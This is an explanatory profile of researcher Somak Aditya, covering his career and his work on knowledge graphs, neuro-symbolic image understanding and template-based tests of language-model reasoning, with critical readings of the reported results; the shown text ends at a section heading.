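# Somak Aditya: his career and research from Arizona State University to IIT Kharagpur

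## Who is Somak Aditya, and how did he come to IIT Kharagpur?

Somak Aditya is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, an engineering university in West Bengal. He studies whether artificial intelligence systems reach right answers through sound reasoning, and how formal logic can help when they don't. He received his doctorate from Arizona State University in 2018, worked at Adobe Research and then Microsoft Research India, and joined IIT Kharagpur in November 2021.

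On his IIT Kharagpur faculty page, Aditya points out that neural networks reached record accuracy on hard tasks while failing at simpler problems of the same kind. Such failures make the networks harder to trust. A pupil who can multiply six-digit numbers but not two-digit ones has probably not learned multiplication, so it would be unwise to rely on the pupil's next answer. Aditya thinks the problem persists in today's models because their training does not explicitly enforce sound reasoning and comes with none of the guarantees of a formal system. Only tests can settle how much this matters in practice, and much of his work consists of such tests.

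### Networks, rules and a car in a lake

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers. Training changes them using examples until the program's outputs are mostly right. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Neither requires people to write down facts, whereas in knowledge representation, an older approach, people write facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them.

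An image-recognition network might label a blurry shape in a photograph of a lake "car" with probability 0.6 and "boat" with probability 0.4. A person would object that a thing surrounded by open water is not a car. Giving this rule a weight, rather than applying it strictly, keeps "car" possible in case a car really has rolled into the lake. A weight of 1 multiplies the probability of any answer that breaks the rule by e⁻¹, about 0.37, so "car" drops to 0.22 while "boat" stays at 0.4. Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives "boat" 64% and "car" 36%, and a larger weight would widen that gap.

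That is a small example of a neuro-symbolic method, one that combines a neural network, which learns from data, with explicit symbols, rules or logic. Aditya uses "neuro-symbolic" in his biography to describe the thesis work for which he is looking for doctoral students.

### From Jadavpur to Arizona

Aditya studied computer science at Jadavpur University in Kolkata (2005–09) and took a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore (2009–11). According to his CV, he wrote his master's dissertation under M. Narasimha Murty on clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups. He then worked in software for three years, first at Yahoo's research and development arm in India from July to November 2011, then at Strand Life Sciences until July 2014.

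Aditya began his doctorate at Arizona State University in 2014, where his two advisers were Chitta Baral and Yezhou Yang. Baral works on knowledge representation. He wrote the Cambridge University Press book *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Declarative Problem Solving* and, according to the university's profile of him, is a past president of KR Inc, a foundation that promotes research on the subject. Yang works on computer vision and robotics. He was still a doctoral student at the University of Maryland when he, Baral and Aditya first published together in 2015. He finished his doctorate in 2016 and is now a tenured associate professor, according to Arizona State University's page on him.

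Aditya completed his thesis, *Knowledge and Reasoning for Image Understanding*, in June 2018. It roughly combines his two advisers' research areas, examining how written knowledge and logical inference can help a program interpret images. He also interned for two summers, at IBM's research lab in India in 2015 and at Verisk Analytics in New Jersey in 2017.

### Adobe Research: a marketing textbook as a graph

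Aditya worked as a research scientist at Adobe Research India from September 2018 to February 2020. His varied projects there shared a practical problem. Neural networks learn best from thousands of hand-labelled examples, and hardly any existed for the tasks at Adobe. Each project used knowledge from other sources to make up for the shortage.

The largest of them concerned knowledge graphs. *Knowledge Graphs*, an Adobe Research post by Kunz (2019) that names Aditya and his colleague Atanu Sinha among its contributors, describes a knowledge graph as a network whose nodes stand for small pieces of information and whose edges stand for the connections between them. Aditya and Sinha (2019) tried to build one from a marketing textbook in *Uncovering Relations for Marketing Knowledge Representations*. They wanted to capture things that marketers know but sales data do not contain. For instance,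 software can group customers by age, income and past purchases, but an experienced marketer may know that grouping them by attitudes and values works better. Textbooks and case studies contain this kind of knowledge, but not in a form software can use. Aditya and Sinha worked only on putting it into a usable form, and left the program that would reason with it for later.

Such a graph is made of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a sentence in the book that advises balancing the costs of positioning a product against price and changes in market share yields DependsOn(costs of positioning, price), among others. Most tools for extracting triples look for named things, such as cities and companies, but marketing prose has few of those. Its concepts are phrases like "evaluate competitive marketing programs", which don't form a tidy hierarchy. Aditya and Sinha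 found that existing graphs of general knowledge represented these concepts poorly. They took many of their relations from one of those graphs, ConceptNet, adjusted the meanings, and added new relations such as UsedBy.

Their pipeline runs in four stages:

1. It separates the sentences that define a term, such as "segmentation", from the rest of the chapter.
2. A parser works out the grammar of each sentence and collects the noun phrases. Every pair of phrases is a candidate.
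3. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts items into categories, gives each pair one of 19 labels: 18 relations, plus one for "no relation".
4. The program merges the small graphs from single sentences wherever they share a phrase.

Everything depends on the classifier, which had very little training data. A marketing expert with more than two decades of experience hand-labelled 415 of the 1,748 candidate triples in 231 sentences. Some of the labels are odd. One makes home ownership a part of religion, presumably because both appeared in the same list of customer traits.

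To add to the 415 examples, Aditya and Sinha started from DualRE, a method that Lin and colleagues had published earlier in 2019. DualRE trains two modules together. The prediction module takes a sentence with two phrases and outputs the relation between them, while the retrieval module takes a relation and ranks the sentences that fit it. Both modules then label unlabelled sentences, DualRE adds the examples on which they agree to the training data, and the cycle repeats.

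What Aditya and Sinha added was logic. They wrote six rules, for example that whatever causes a thing also enables it, or that nothing can be both the first and the last stage of the same process. (They had tried to have a program learn the rules from the labels, but with so few labels it came up only with trivial ones.) A Markov logic network then learned a weight for each rule from the expert's triples. This is a framework in which a possible state of the world becomes more probable the more weighted rules it satisfies. "Causes implies enables" received a weight of 3.62; the rule that "related to" works in both directions got only 0.48. The weights then correct the network's output by the same arithmetic as in the lake:

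$$t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big\{-\sum_n C\,\lambda_n\,\big(1 - r_n(x,y)\big)\Big\}$$

Here *p* is the probability the network assigns to relation *y* for example *x*, *λₙ* is the weight of rule *n*, and *rₙ* is how fully the rule holds, from 0 to 1, if *y* is the answer. *C* sets how much the rules count overall. A rule that holds completely does not change the probability.

Aditya and Sinha set aside 53 triples for validation, which is testing done while a system is still being adjusted, and another 53 for the final test. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true relations that it finds. F1 is a kind of average of the two that is low if either one is low.

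| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, without rules | 96.4 | 50.9 | 66.6 |
| Validation, with rules | 88.9 | 60.4 | 71.9 |
| Test, without rules | 59.4 | 41.5 | 48.8 |
| Test, with rules | 28.6 | 56.6 | 37.9 |

The rules helped in validation but hurt in the test. The test percentages fit 22 right answers out of 37 without the rules and 30 out of 105 with them, which would mean eight more correct relations but sixty more wrong ones. In their conclusion, Aditya and Sinha report improvements but concede that the results are "not always conclusive". The concession is more credible than the reported improvements. With 53 triples, a difference of two or three points would mean nothing, but an eleven-point drop is hard to dismiss.

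The rules themselves may not have been at fault. Removing any single rule did not change the scores. A run with just one rule (if A is part of B, then B has A) still scored only 39.5 on the test, and such a simple rule seems unlikely to cause errors about marketing. The problem more likely lies in how the rules enter the training cycle, where a wrong label accepted early becomes training data for the next round, though Aditya and Sinha did not test that.

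Adobe still patented the pipeline. The abstract of Aditya and Sinha (2022), *Creating a knowledge graph based on text-based knowledge corpora*, describes extracting noun phrases, using a classifier that is not limited to named entities, building a small graph for each sentence, and merging the graphs, but it does not mention the logical rules. Patents do not require accuracy figures, and the grant of this one is not evidence that the graph was good.

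### Adobe Research: requests and reading

A second patent is about software that takes orders in plain language. Such software has to work out what the user wants, called the *intent*, and the details of the request, which fill *slots*. *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020) gives the example of a user asking to hear "Hey Jude" by The Beatles. The intent is to play a song, and the two slots are the title and the artist. It makes sense to predict the intent and slots together, because a request to play a song will probably contain a title, and a title makes it more likely that the user wants a song.

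In *Predicting joint intent-slot structure*, a US patent, Aditya and five co-inventors address the case where a company wants to predict this structure for requests about a new subject but has few labelled examples. In an invented example, the new subject is photo editing, and a well-labelled collection of requests exists for music players. The patent's method takes an unlabelled request, "raise the brightness by 20", and removes the specific values to leave a template. It then finds a similar template among the music requests, such as "raise the volume by [number]", and fills in an arbitrary number. The existing music model can label that sentence, and a hand-made mapping converts the labels back to photo editing, so that volume becomes brightness.

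Labels made this way will often be wrong, and the inventors call them noisy. The network trains on clean and noisy examples together, but the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, weights them differently. It makes sense to give mistakes on clean examples more weight, so that the network can learn from the borrowed labels without their outweighing the reliable ones.

Aditya dates both patents to 2022 on his CV and to 2021 on his publications page. The official record of the knowledge graph patent shows that Adobe filed the application on 17 October 2019, that it was published on 22 April 2021, and that the patent was granted on 20 December 2022. On the publications page he therefore gives the year the application was published, and on the CV the year of the grant. Patent Leaderboard, a website that lists patents by inventor, dates the grant of the intent patent to 18 October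 2022. It also lists a third patent, dated 9 January 2024, which has the knowledge graph title and is missing from the CV.

Aditya was also one of six people behind Navigation.ai, a tool for exploring a collection of documents without knowing what to search for. *Exploratory Navigation and Selective Reading* (Modani, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool labels each paragraph with the titles of Wikipedia articles. It picks the ten titles that fit best, removes the overlap between them, and keeps the five strongest. For example, once "immigration" is on the list, "immigration law" counts only for what it adds. The tool then groups the titles under broader headings from DBpedia, a structured database drawn from Wikipedia.

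Modani and colleagues tried the tool on the 2016 US presidential debates. Under the heading "dispute", it put Donald Trump's remarks under border control and Hillary Clinton's under immigration law, and the paragraphs behind those labels showed the candidates taking opposite sides. In a user study on six small collections, people rated the match between concepts and paragraphs 3.72 or 3.56 out of 5, depending on which they started from. These scores are decent, but they are weak evidence because the two-page paper doesn't report the number of participants or compare the tool with any other.

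### Microsoft and IIT Kharagpur

In February 2020 Aditya joined Microsoft Research India as a postdoctoral researcher, where he moved from research on images and marketing to studying how language models reason. His adviser was Monojit Choudhury, who had been at the lab since 2009. Choudhury is now a professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. According to his MBZUAI profile, he studies the intersection of language technology and society, in particular how well models represent the world's languages and cultures. He told MBZUAI that he left industry for the kind of deep research that "really can only be done in academia".

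Aditya had made the same move about two years before him, becoming an assistant professor at IIT Kharagpur in November 2021. Baral and Choudhury had both studied there, though Aditya had not. He has since taught machine learning, information retrieval and an introductory programming class of 196 students, and he has kept working with both of his former advisers.

He still holds the post. The 2026 version of his faculty page lists four doctoral students and a current project with Microsoft's Indian lab. IIT Kharagpur's *Udbhabon@KGP* (2025), the newsletter the computer science department started that December, lists him among the professors who had just won research funding.

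## How did his doctoral work combine vision with reasoning?

By 2015 a neural network could write a passable caption for an ordinary photograph. It learned from thousands of captioned photographs and went straight from pixels to words, with no intermediate step that a person could inspect. Aditya (2017), in *Explainable Image Understanding Using Vision and Reasoning*, a summary of his doctoral research, called the accuracy of such networks impressive but wanted systems that could also justify their answers to a user. His dissertation also addresses the networks' failure to make explicit use of background knowledge. The pixels alone aren't enough to answer what the animal in a photograph has in common with an elephant, for example, if the photograph doesn't show an elephant.

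Aditya's remedy was to divide the work between a neural network, which lists what it detects in an image, and a second program, which combines that list with written knowledge. In an early project, such a program could identify which hand was aligning the ruler in a video of someone drawing a line. The scene was staged, though, and ordinary photographs are much messier.

### A graph between the photograph and the caption

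Aditya, Yang and colleagues (2015) presented the first system for ordinary photographs in *From Images to Sentences through Scene Description Graphs using Commonsense Reasoning*. A Scene Description Graph has nodes for things and actions, and its edges show each thing's role. For a person in shorts, the action "wear" has an edge labelled *agent* to "person" and another labelled *recipient* to "shorts".

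The vision part of the system detects objects (of 200 kinds), the type of scene (one of 205) and short phrases such as "dog run" (from a list of 1,000). Many of its detections are wrong. The reasoning part tries to repair them, mostly with knowledge from about 16,000 captions in Flickr8k, a collection of some 8,000 photographs, largely of people and dogs outdoors. It works in four steps:

1. The type of scene suggests things that the vision part has no label for. An airport terminal, for example, probably has a waiting room.
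2. If the vision part is unsure of an object, the program considers similar objects and picks the one that best fits the rest of the scene. A doubtful bathing cap may become some other kind of headwear.
3. The program looks for an action that connects the objects. For a person and swimming trunks it finds "wear", but also "climb" and "sniff", because the captions mention tree trunks too. Swimming trunks are clothing, so it keeps only actions that some caption links to clothing.
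4. Templates turn the edges into sentences such as "a person is wearing shorts".

The captions first have to become a graph. *Image Understanding using Vision and Reasoning through Scene Description Graph* (Aditya, Yang and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the work, describes how K-Parser converts English sentences into graphs of this kind. Aditya had worked on K-Parser with Sharma, Vo and Baral for a 2015 paper on the Winograd schema challenge, in which a program must determine what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the program needs knowledge about trophies and suitcases, and the 2015 paper paired the parser with a module that searches for such knowledge.

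To test the captions, Aditya and colleagues paid online raters to score each one's relevance to its photograph from 1 to 5. They compared the captions with those from a neural network by Karpathy and Li.

| Photographs | Karpathy and Li | Scene Description Graph | Human caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 2.08 | 2.82 | 4.69 |
| Flickr30k | 1.93 | 2.43 | 4.78 |
| MS-COCO | 2.69 | 2.14 | 4.71 |

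The graph did better than the network on the two Flickr collections and worse on MS-COCO, which is larger and more varied. The pattern was the same when searching for a photograph by its description. On Flickr30k, the graph ranked the right photograph first for 26.5% of queries, against 15.2% for the network, but on MS-COCO it did so for 19.3%, against 20.9%. Aditya and colleagues attributed the weaker captions on MS-COCO to the limited coverage of the knowledge from Flickr8k, which is a serious limitation for a method whose main advantage is meant to be background knowledge.

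Even on Flickr8k, only 8% of the actions in the graphs matched those that human annotators had listed, compared with 15.2% for the network's captions.

For the journal version, Aditya and colleagues added a newer network, Show and Tell, and had new raters judge captions for MS-COCO. Show and Tell scored 3.59, Karpathy and Li's network 3.20 and the graph 3.11. The gap was far wider on BLEU, an automatic score that counts words and phrases shared with human captions. BLEU can give low scores to correct captions built from templates. One such caption from the graph scored 20, while a network's correct caption scored 90. However, the raters also ranked the graph last.

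### How probabilistic soft logic weighs the rules

Aditya's next systems used probabilistic soft logic (PSL), which Bach, Getoor and colleagues had developed. Statements in PSL have truth values between 0 and 1, and rules have weights.

Suppose a photograph shows horses in front of a partly hidden building, and the question is what the building is. One rule says that the answer is "barn" if a barn is a kind of building (truth 0.9) and barns go with the other things in the picture (truth 0.8). PSL gives the two conditions together a truth of max(0, 0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.7. If "the answer is barn" has a truth of only 0.4, the rule is missed by 0.3, and a weight of 2 makes the penalty 0.6. In general:

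$$\text{penalty} = \text{weight} \times \max(0,\ \text{truth of conditions} - \text{truth of conclusion})$$

Inference finds the truth values with the lowest total penalty. This alone would allow a useless solution in which every possible answer has a truth value of 1 and every rule is satisfied. Aditya and his co-authors therefore capped the sum of the answers' truth values, so that raising one answer's value can require lowering another's.

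Suppose the cap is 1 and a second rule, with weight 1 and conditions of truth 0.6, supports "church". Setting barn to 0.4 and church to 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.6, all from the barn rule. Setting barn to 0.7 and church to 0.3 gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.3, all from the church rule, so "barn" ranks higher.

The Markov logic networks that Aditya later used at Adobe treat each statement as either true or false, which makes the best combination hard to find. PSL also allows values in between, which turns the search into a convex problem. This makes it much faster, because any minimum the program finds is the best one.

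### Questions about photographs

The numbers above are invented, but the barn example comes from Aditya, Yang and Baral (2018), *Explicit Reasoning over End-to-End Neural Architectures for Visual Question Answering*. A neural network answered "church" for a photograph, and their PSL layer corrected this to "barn" because of the horses and a fence. They also tried the layer on a picture of an actual church. It still gave the right answer, based on crosses on top of the building, so it was not simply changing every "church" to "barn".

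The layer starts with the network's answers and their confidences. A second network writes short captions for different parts of the image, and a parser turns the captions and the question into triples such as (man, wearing, shirt). Rules then compare the triples, using a table of word similarities to give partial credit for matching similar phrases, such as "parked near" and "standing beside".

For the main test, Aditya and colleagues used VQA, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and a network by Lu and colleagues. They left out yes/no and counting questions. On 6,483 questions of ten types that call for a specific sort of answer, such as "what animal is", accuracy rose from 48.49% with the network alone to 48.58%, a gain of about six correct answers. Adding ConceptNet as another source of word similarities lowered accuracy to 48.42%, slightly below the network alone.

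Elsewhere the layer mostly lowered accuracy, including on all five types of colour question and on 14 of 17 general types. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, the layer without ConceptNet gave about 270 fewer right answers out of 56,554. Aditya and colleagues rightly point out that reasoning can't help if the network has not detected the right colour, but an ideal layer would then leave the network's answer unchanged. The barn example shows that such a layer can correct a network, but the scores don't show that it does so more often than it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

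### Four pictures and one word

Perhaps VQA was the wrong test, since many of its questions only require recognising an object. In *Combining Knowledge and Reasoning through Probabilistic Soft Logic for Image Puzzle Solving*, Aditya, Yang and colleagues collected 3,333 riddles from puzzle websites. Each riddle requires more than that, because the solver must find the word that connects four pictures. For example, the answer for pictures of an autumn wood, a waterfall, rain and a toppling statue is "fall".

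An image classifier supplies 20 labels for each picture, and these can be badly wrong. *Answering Image Riddles using Vision and Reasoning through Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Aditya, Yang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an aardvark labelled "dinosaur", "reptile" and "monster". The program then searches ConceptNet for related words, including words for things with similar parts and properties, and keeps up to 2,500 candidates. PSL rules link labels to candidates, giving more weight to closer links and less to vague words that have many connections. The program narrows the candidates for each picture, then runs PSL once more on all four pictures together. Each run involves about 50,000 rules and takes around four seconds.

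The score is the similarity between the correct word and the best of the program's ten answers, not the share of riddles solved. The figures here use WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure similarity. With a commercial classifier from Clarifai, the score was 26.2 for the labels alone, 34.9 after the ConceptNet search and 40.3 after PSL. People scored 68.9. With ResNet, a classifier whose labels alone scored higher, the three scores were 35.0, 38.5 and 39.9.

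Aditya and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the reasoning model, but on these figures, looking up related words raised the scores more than the logic did. A second similarity measure, based on the contexts in which words appear in news articles, shows a gain for PSL with the Clarifai labels but almost none overall with ResNet (68.3 to 68.5).

Human raters also scored the full system's answers slightly higher for correctness, at 2.6 out of 6, compared with 2.4 and 2.3 for the two classifiers alone. A score of 2 meant that the answer fitted one of the four pictures, and 3 meant that it fitted two. Still, this is better evidence that background knowledge helps than anything in the VQA results.

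### What the logic explains

The work aimed for answers that could be explained as well as accurate ones. PSL can list the rules and facts that support an answer, which Aditya's project page, *Vision and Reasoning*, calls "post-hoc interpretability", or explanation after the fact. A user who sees "crosses, on top of, building" in the list can check the picture for crosses. If there are none, the user knows which part of the system went wrong.

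But the logic layer explains only its own step, not the network beneath it. In the journal paper on Scene Description Graphs, the graph for a photograph of a person with a backpack contains an "erected stone". The system can trace the stone to a detected cemetery, since cemeteries tend to have such stones, but no rule explains why the vision part detected a cemetery, or an artichoke, which was also among its top detections. The VQA layer has the same gap, because it takes the network's confidence in each answer as given. Aditya and colleagues also acknowledge that measuring the quality of the listed evidence is an open problem, and they did not test whether the evidence helps people catch wrong answers.

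### Teaching the network instead

Aditya, Yang and Baral (2019) point out in their survey of the field, *Integrating Knowledge and Reasoning in Image Understanding*, that a layer on top also cannot send errors back to the network, so the network never learns from the rules. In *Spatial Knowledge Distillation to aid Visual Reasoning*, Aditya, Saha and colleagues (2018) tried to put the knowledge into the network itself through distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher.

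Here the teacher gets extra help. Computer-generated training images come with a list of every object and its position. PSL matches phrases in the question, such as "the big sphere", to objects on the list and produces a mask that hides most of the image except the areas around those objects. The teacher sees the masked image, while the student sees the whole one and learns from both the correct answer and the teacher's:

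$$\text{loss} = (1-\pi)\,\ell_1(\text{student},\ \text{correct answer}) + \pi\,\ell_2(\text{student},\ \text{teacher})$$

The two ℓ terms measure how far the student is from each, and π sets how much weight the teacher gets. The best results came when the two networks took turns learning from each other, with π at 0.9.

Aditya and colleagues tested this on Sort-of-CLEVR, which has simple images of six coloured shapes, and on CLEVR, which has three-dimensional scenes and questions that take several steps. The baseline was a different network in each case. The figures are percentages of right answers:

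| | Baseline | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort-of-CLEVR | 82 | 95.7 | 88.2 |
| CLEVR | 53 | 58 | 55 |

The student's score is what matters, because the teacher needs the list of objects even during the test. The 6.2-point gain on Sort-of-CLEVR is substantial, but the CLEVR result is weak. Other researchers had reported 61% for the same baseline network, higher than both the teacher's and the student's scores, and the best published score was already 97.8%. Aditya and colleagues had wanted to use a stronger baseline on CLEVR but could not reproduce its results, mainly because its developers had trained it on ten graphics processors at once.

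Because the student answers by itself, users also lose what the logic layer was meant to provide, a list of satisfied rules they could check.

All of these scores are now out of date. Large vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, now answer such questions directly. Distillation is still in use. *Distilling 3D Spatial Reasoning into a Lightweight Vision-Language Model with CoT* (2026) transfers spatial reasoning from a large model to one about a third of its size, and *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does something similar for models that control robots. In both, the teacher is another neural network instead of a set of logical rules. Two papers can't show that explicit logic layers are no longer used, though, and Aditya himself has since combined logic with language models.

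## What did his tests of language models' reasoning find, and do the findings still hold?

At Microsoft Research India, Aditya moved from building programs that reason to testing whether language models could already do so. His first tests used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the hypothesis "Norman loves the piano" contradicts the premise "Norman hated all musical instruments".

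To reach that conclusion, a reader has to know that a piano is a musical instrument. Other pairs require counting or working out which event came first. Researchers usually reported one percentage for a whole collection of pairs, so a score of 85% could mean that a model was fairly good at everything, or that it was perfect at grammar but very poor at reasoning about time. Aditya and his adviser, Monojit Choudhury, wanted a separate score for each kind of reasoning.

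### Sorting the questions

*TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) divided the reasoning into 15 categories in three groups. The linguistic categories cover changes of wording and grammar. The logical categories cover words such as "not", "or" and "if", as well as time, space and cause. The knowledge categories cover facts that neither sentence states. Two trained annotators marked which categories were needed for each of 10,071 sentence pairs from MultiNLI, a standard NLI collection.

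Joshi and colleagues then tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor from Facebook. On MultiNLI overall, BERT scored about 85% and RoBERTa 90–92%. Both did well when the two sentences differed mainly in grammar or the answer depended on a negation. They did worse on pairs involving "if" sentences, cause and effect, relations between things, and pronouns.

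The categories are less reliable than they look. On 600 pairs that both annotators labelled, their average agreement was 0.226, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Joshi and colleagues call this reasonable, which seems generous. Only 19 pairs fell into the piano example's category, too few for a meaningful score. A large share of the negation pairs had the answer "contradicts", so a model could do well on them by giving that answer whenever "not" appeared.

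### Tests from templates

The next step was to write new sentences instead of sorting existing ones. For example, a template can pair the premise "{Name 1} and {Name 2} are from {Country 1} and {Country 2} respectively" with the hypothesis "{Name 1} is from {Country 2}". The answer is "contradicts" for any names and countries, as long as the countries differ. A program can fill in such a template to produce a thousand pairs that need the same reasoning. The method extends CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues had based on software testing the year before.

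Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury wrote 194 templates for *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* (2021). Later that year they expanded the collection to 363 templates and 363,000 pairs in *LoNLI*, which became a journal article in 2023. Writing the full set took about 40 hours.

BERT's accuracy fell from 84.5% on MultiNLI to 59.4% on the templates, and RoBERTa's from 90.2% to 68.2%. (Both papers give exactly these averages, though the second has almost twice as many templates, so the figures probably describe only the smaller set.) The scores by type of reasoning, from the first paper, vary much more. These are some of the 17 types, in percent:

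| Type of reasoning | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 96 | 100 |
| Cause and effect | 70 | 93 |
| Negation | 67 | 67 |
| Time | 47 | 61 |
| Numbers | 31 | 53 |
| Space | 53 | 36 |
| Implied meaning | 30 | 35 |

RoBERTa was better overall but worse at spatial reasoning, a difference that a single average score would hide. The templates also confirmed the suspicion about "not". Given the premise that Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively, RoBERTa tended to label "Margaret is not from Russia" a contradiction.

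Even within one template, scores could vary widely. In one, the premise has the form "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer", and the hypothesis is that Stephen is a dancer. BERT recognised the contradiction 0% of the time when the profession was engineer and 92% when it was professor. A model that had learned what "but not" means would score about the same for every profession.

Some of the low scores may be due to the test questions rather than the models. In one template for implied meaning, toothpaste and eyeliner lie on a table and Jane asks for the eyeliner. The official answer is that it follows that she did not ask for the toothpaste, but the human annotators split evenly between "follows" and "neither".

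Tarunesh and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the templates. After training on 2% of the pairs, it scored nearly 100% on every type, probably because it learned the templates rather than the reasoning. When they left one type out of the training, RoBERTa did much worse on that type. For example, it scored 57% on "and" and "or" after training on all the other types, on which it scored close to 99%. This is decent evidence for the original idea, since skill at one type apparently did not bring skill at the others.

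### Could people predict the models?

A system is hard to trust if its behaviour is hard to predict, so Tarunesh and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's answers, including the wrong ones. They recruited ten people who had taken part in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a language-puzzle contest. For each of 125 new pairs, the participants saw five similar pairs with the model's answers and the words that seemed to have influenced it most.

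For BERT, they guessed an average of 58.7 answers correctly when the similar pairs came from MultiNLI, and 61.4 when they came from the templates. Picking at random among three answers would give about 42. With similar pairs from the templates, they did 12.5% better for RoBERTa than for BERT, which would be about 69 correct if the gain is relative. Tarunesh and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa is more predictable.

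It may be, but RoBERTa is also right more often, so participants who worked out the correct answers themselves would also have predicted it better. *Reasoning in NLP*, a page on Aditya's website, adds that the study shows summaries of a model's behaviour lead to better explanations. The evidence is the rise from 58.7 to 61.4, a difference of fewer than three answers, while individual participants typically differed from the average by about seven.

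### Forty-four ways to change a question

Mathematics suits such tests because most questions have one right answer. Aditya had worked at Microsoft with Vishesh Agarwal and Navin Goyal on a study of how well transformers (the type of network behind BERT and most later language models) simplify polynomials. They presented it at a workshop in 2021.

After moving to Kharagpur, he joined a larger project led from Singapore. In *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions*, Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) took five school mathematics questions and five programming tasks that the best models could already solve, and altered each one in up to 44 ways. The "ontology" is their catalogue of these alterations, arranged from broad kinds, such as changing the logic or the format, to specific ones, such as requiring the answer in binary. GPT-4 drafted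 the new questions and doctoral students checked them. Only a third of the drafts that had passed an automatic filter were correct without changes. The final set had 216 mathematics questions and 219 programming ones.

In one example, a merchant can buy jewellery for $5,000 or gadgets for $8,000. Jewellery will rise in value by 2.5% and gadgets by 1.2%, so the best profit is $125, from the jewellery. The altered version replaces 2.5% with *x*%. Jewellery now earns 50*x* dollars and gadgets still earn $96, so the correct answer depends on whether *x* is above 1.92 and can't be a single number.

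The table compares scores on the altered questions with scores on GSM8K, the full collection that the five mathematics questions came from. "Abstract" questions ask for a formula, a range or the answer to a hypothetical. "Critical" questions contain gaps, errors or contradictions, or need separate cases, like the merchant question.

| Model | GSM8K | All altered | Reformatted | Abstract | Critical |
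|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 25.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 74.2 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.2 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 56.0 |

Every model's score dropped. GPT-3.5 failed most questions even when only the setting, the order of the information or the format changed. GPT-4o and o1-preview hardly had that problem in mathematics, but they lost points on questions that asked for something new. A critic of the study might object that those are not slight variations.

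Hong and colleagues checked whether the altered questions were simply harder. Three undergraduates solved them on paper and scored 98.4% on alterations that added no steps, almost the same as on the originals, though they took longer. The models averaged 44.4% on those questions, a drop of 31.6 points, so difficulty does not explain the whole drop, at least for the weaker models that pull the average down. The results were also less settled for programming than for mathematics. On programming, o1-preview fell from 92.4% on the full collection to 76.8% on the altered tasks, and even reformatting lowered its score to 75%.

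These findings all come from 216 questions built from ten starting questions. A model that misreads the merchant's problem may get many of its variants wrong for the same reason, so the 216 questions provide much less information than 216 unrelated ones would.

### Oranges in the garage

The most recent of these tests, *PRAGWORLD*, comes from Aditya's own group. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) altered conversations between two people and asked language models yes/no questions about them. They presented the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026.

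Suppose Alice asks Bob whether he left the oranges in the garage, and he replies that he left the watermelons there. She asks whether Noah left oranges there, and Bob says he didn't. Bob also mentions two strawberries in the backyard. Did anyone leave oranges in the garage? As far as the conversation goes, no. Now make one small change at a time:

- Change "didn't" to "did", and the answer becomes yes, because Noah left some.
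- Swap "oranges" and "watermelons" in the first exchange, and the answer is again yes, because Bob left them.
- Change two strawberries to three, and the answer is still no.

Those are three of the seven kinds of change. The other four replace one thing with another, swap "all" and "some", swap "and" and "or", or insert an odd detail such as a birthday cake that changes colour when people clap. People wrote the 500 items in the manual set. For the synthetic set of 2,114, GPT-4 wrote new conversations, a program altered them, and people supplied the answers.

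The main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test items for which a model answers the original and all its altered versions correctly. In the example, a model would have to get all four versions right. These are results on the manual set, in percent:

| Model | Original | Altered | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.98 | 48.76 | 14.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.49 | 72.14 | 48.98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.43 | 70.90 | 42.86 |
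| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.65 | 80.35 | 61.22 |

GPT-3.5 was about as accurate on the altered conversations (70.90%) as on the originals (71.43%). Its robust accuracy was only 42.86%, largely because that measure requires correct answers to an original and all its altered versions. The percentages fit 98 originals and 402 altered versions, or about four alterations for each original. If GPT-3.5's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got roughly a fifth of these sets completely right, less than half of its actual score.

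GPT-3.5 was still inconsistent. The same percentages imply that it answered 70 originals correctly but got at least one altered version wrong for 28 of them. For anyone who checked only the original, a correct answer would have been misleading about 40% of the time.

Vashistha and colleagues interpret such failures as a weak "local world model", meaning that the model loses track of who put what where. Their breakdown by type of question suggests a narrower problem for GPT-3.5, which struggled mostly with questions about people's certainty and knowledge. It answered "no" to all 90 manual questions about whether somebody is "sure" of something, but the right answer was "yes" for 57 of them. Together with questions about what somebody "knows", these account for 87 of its 145 mistakes.

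### Looking for harmful layers

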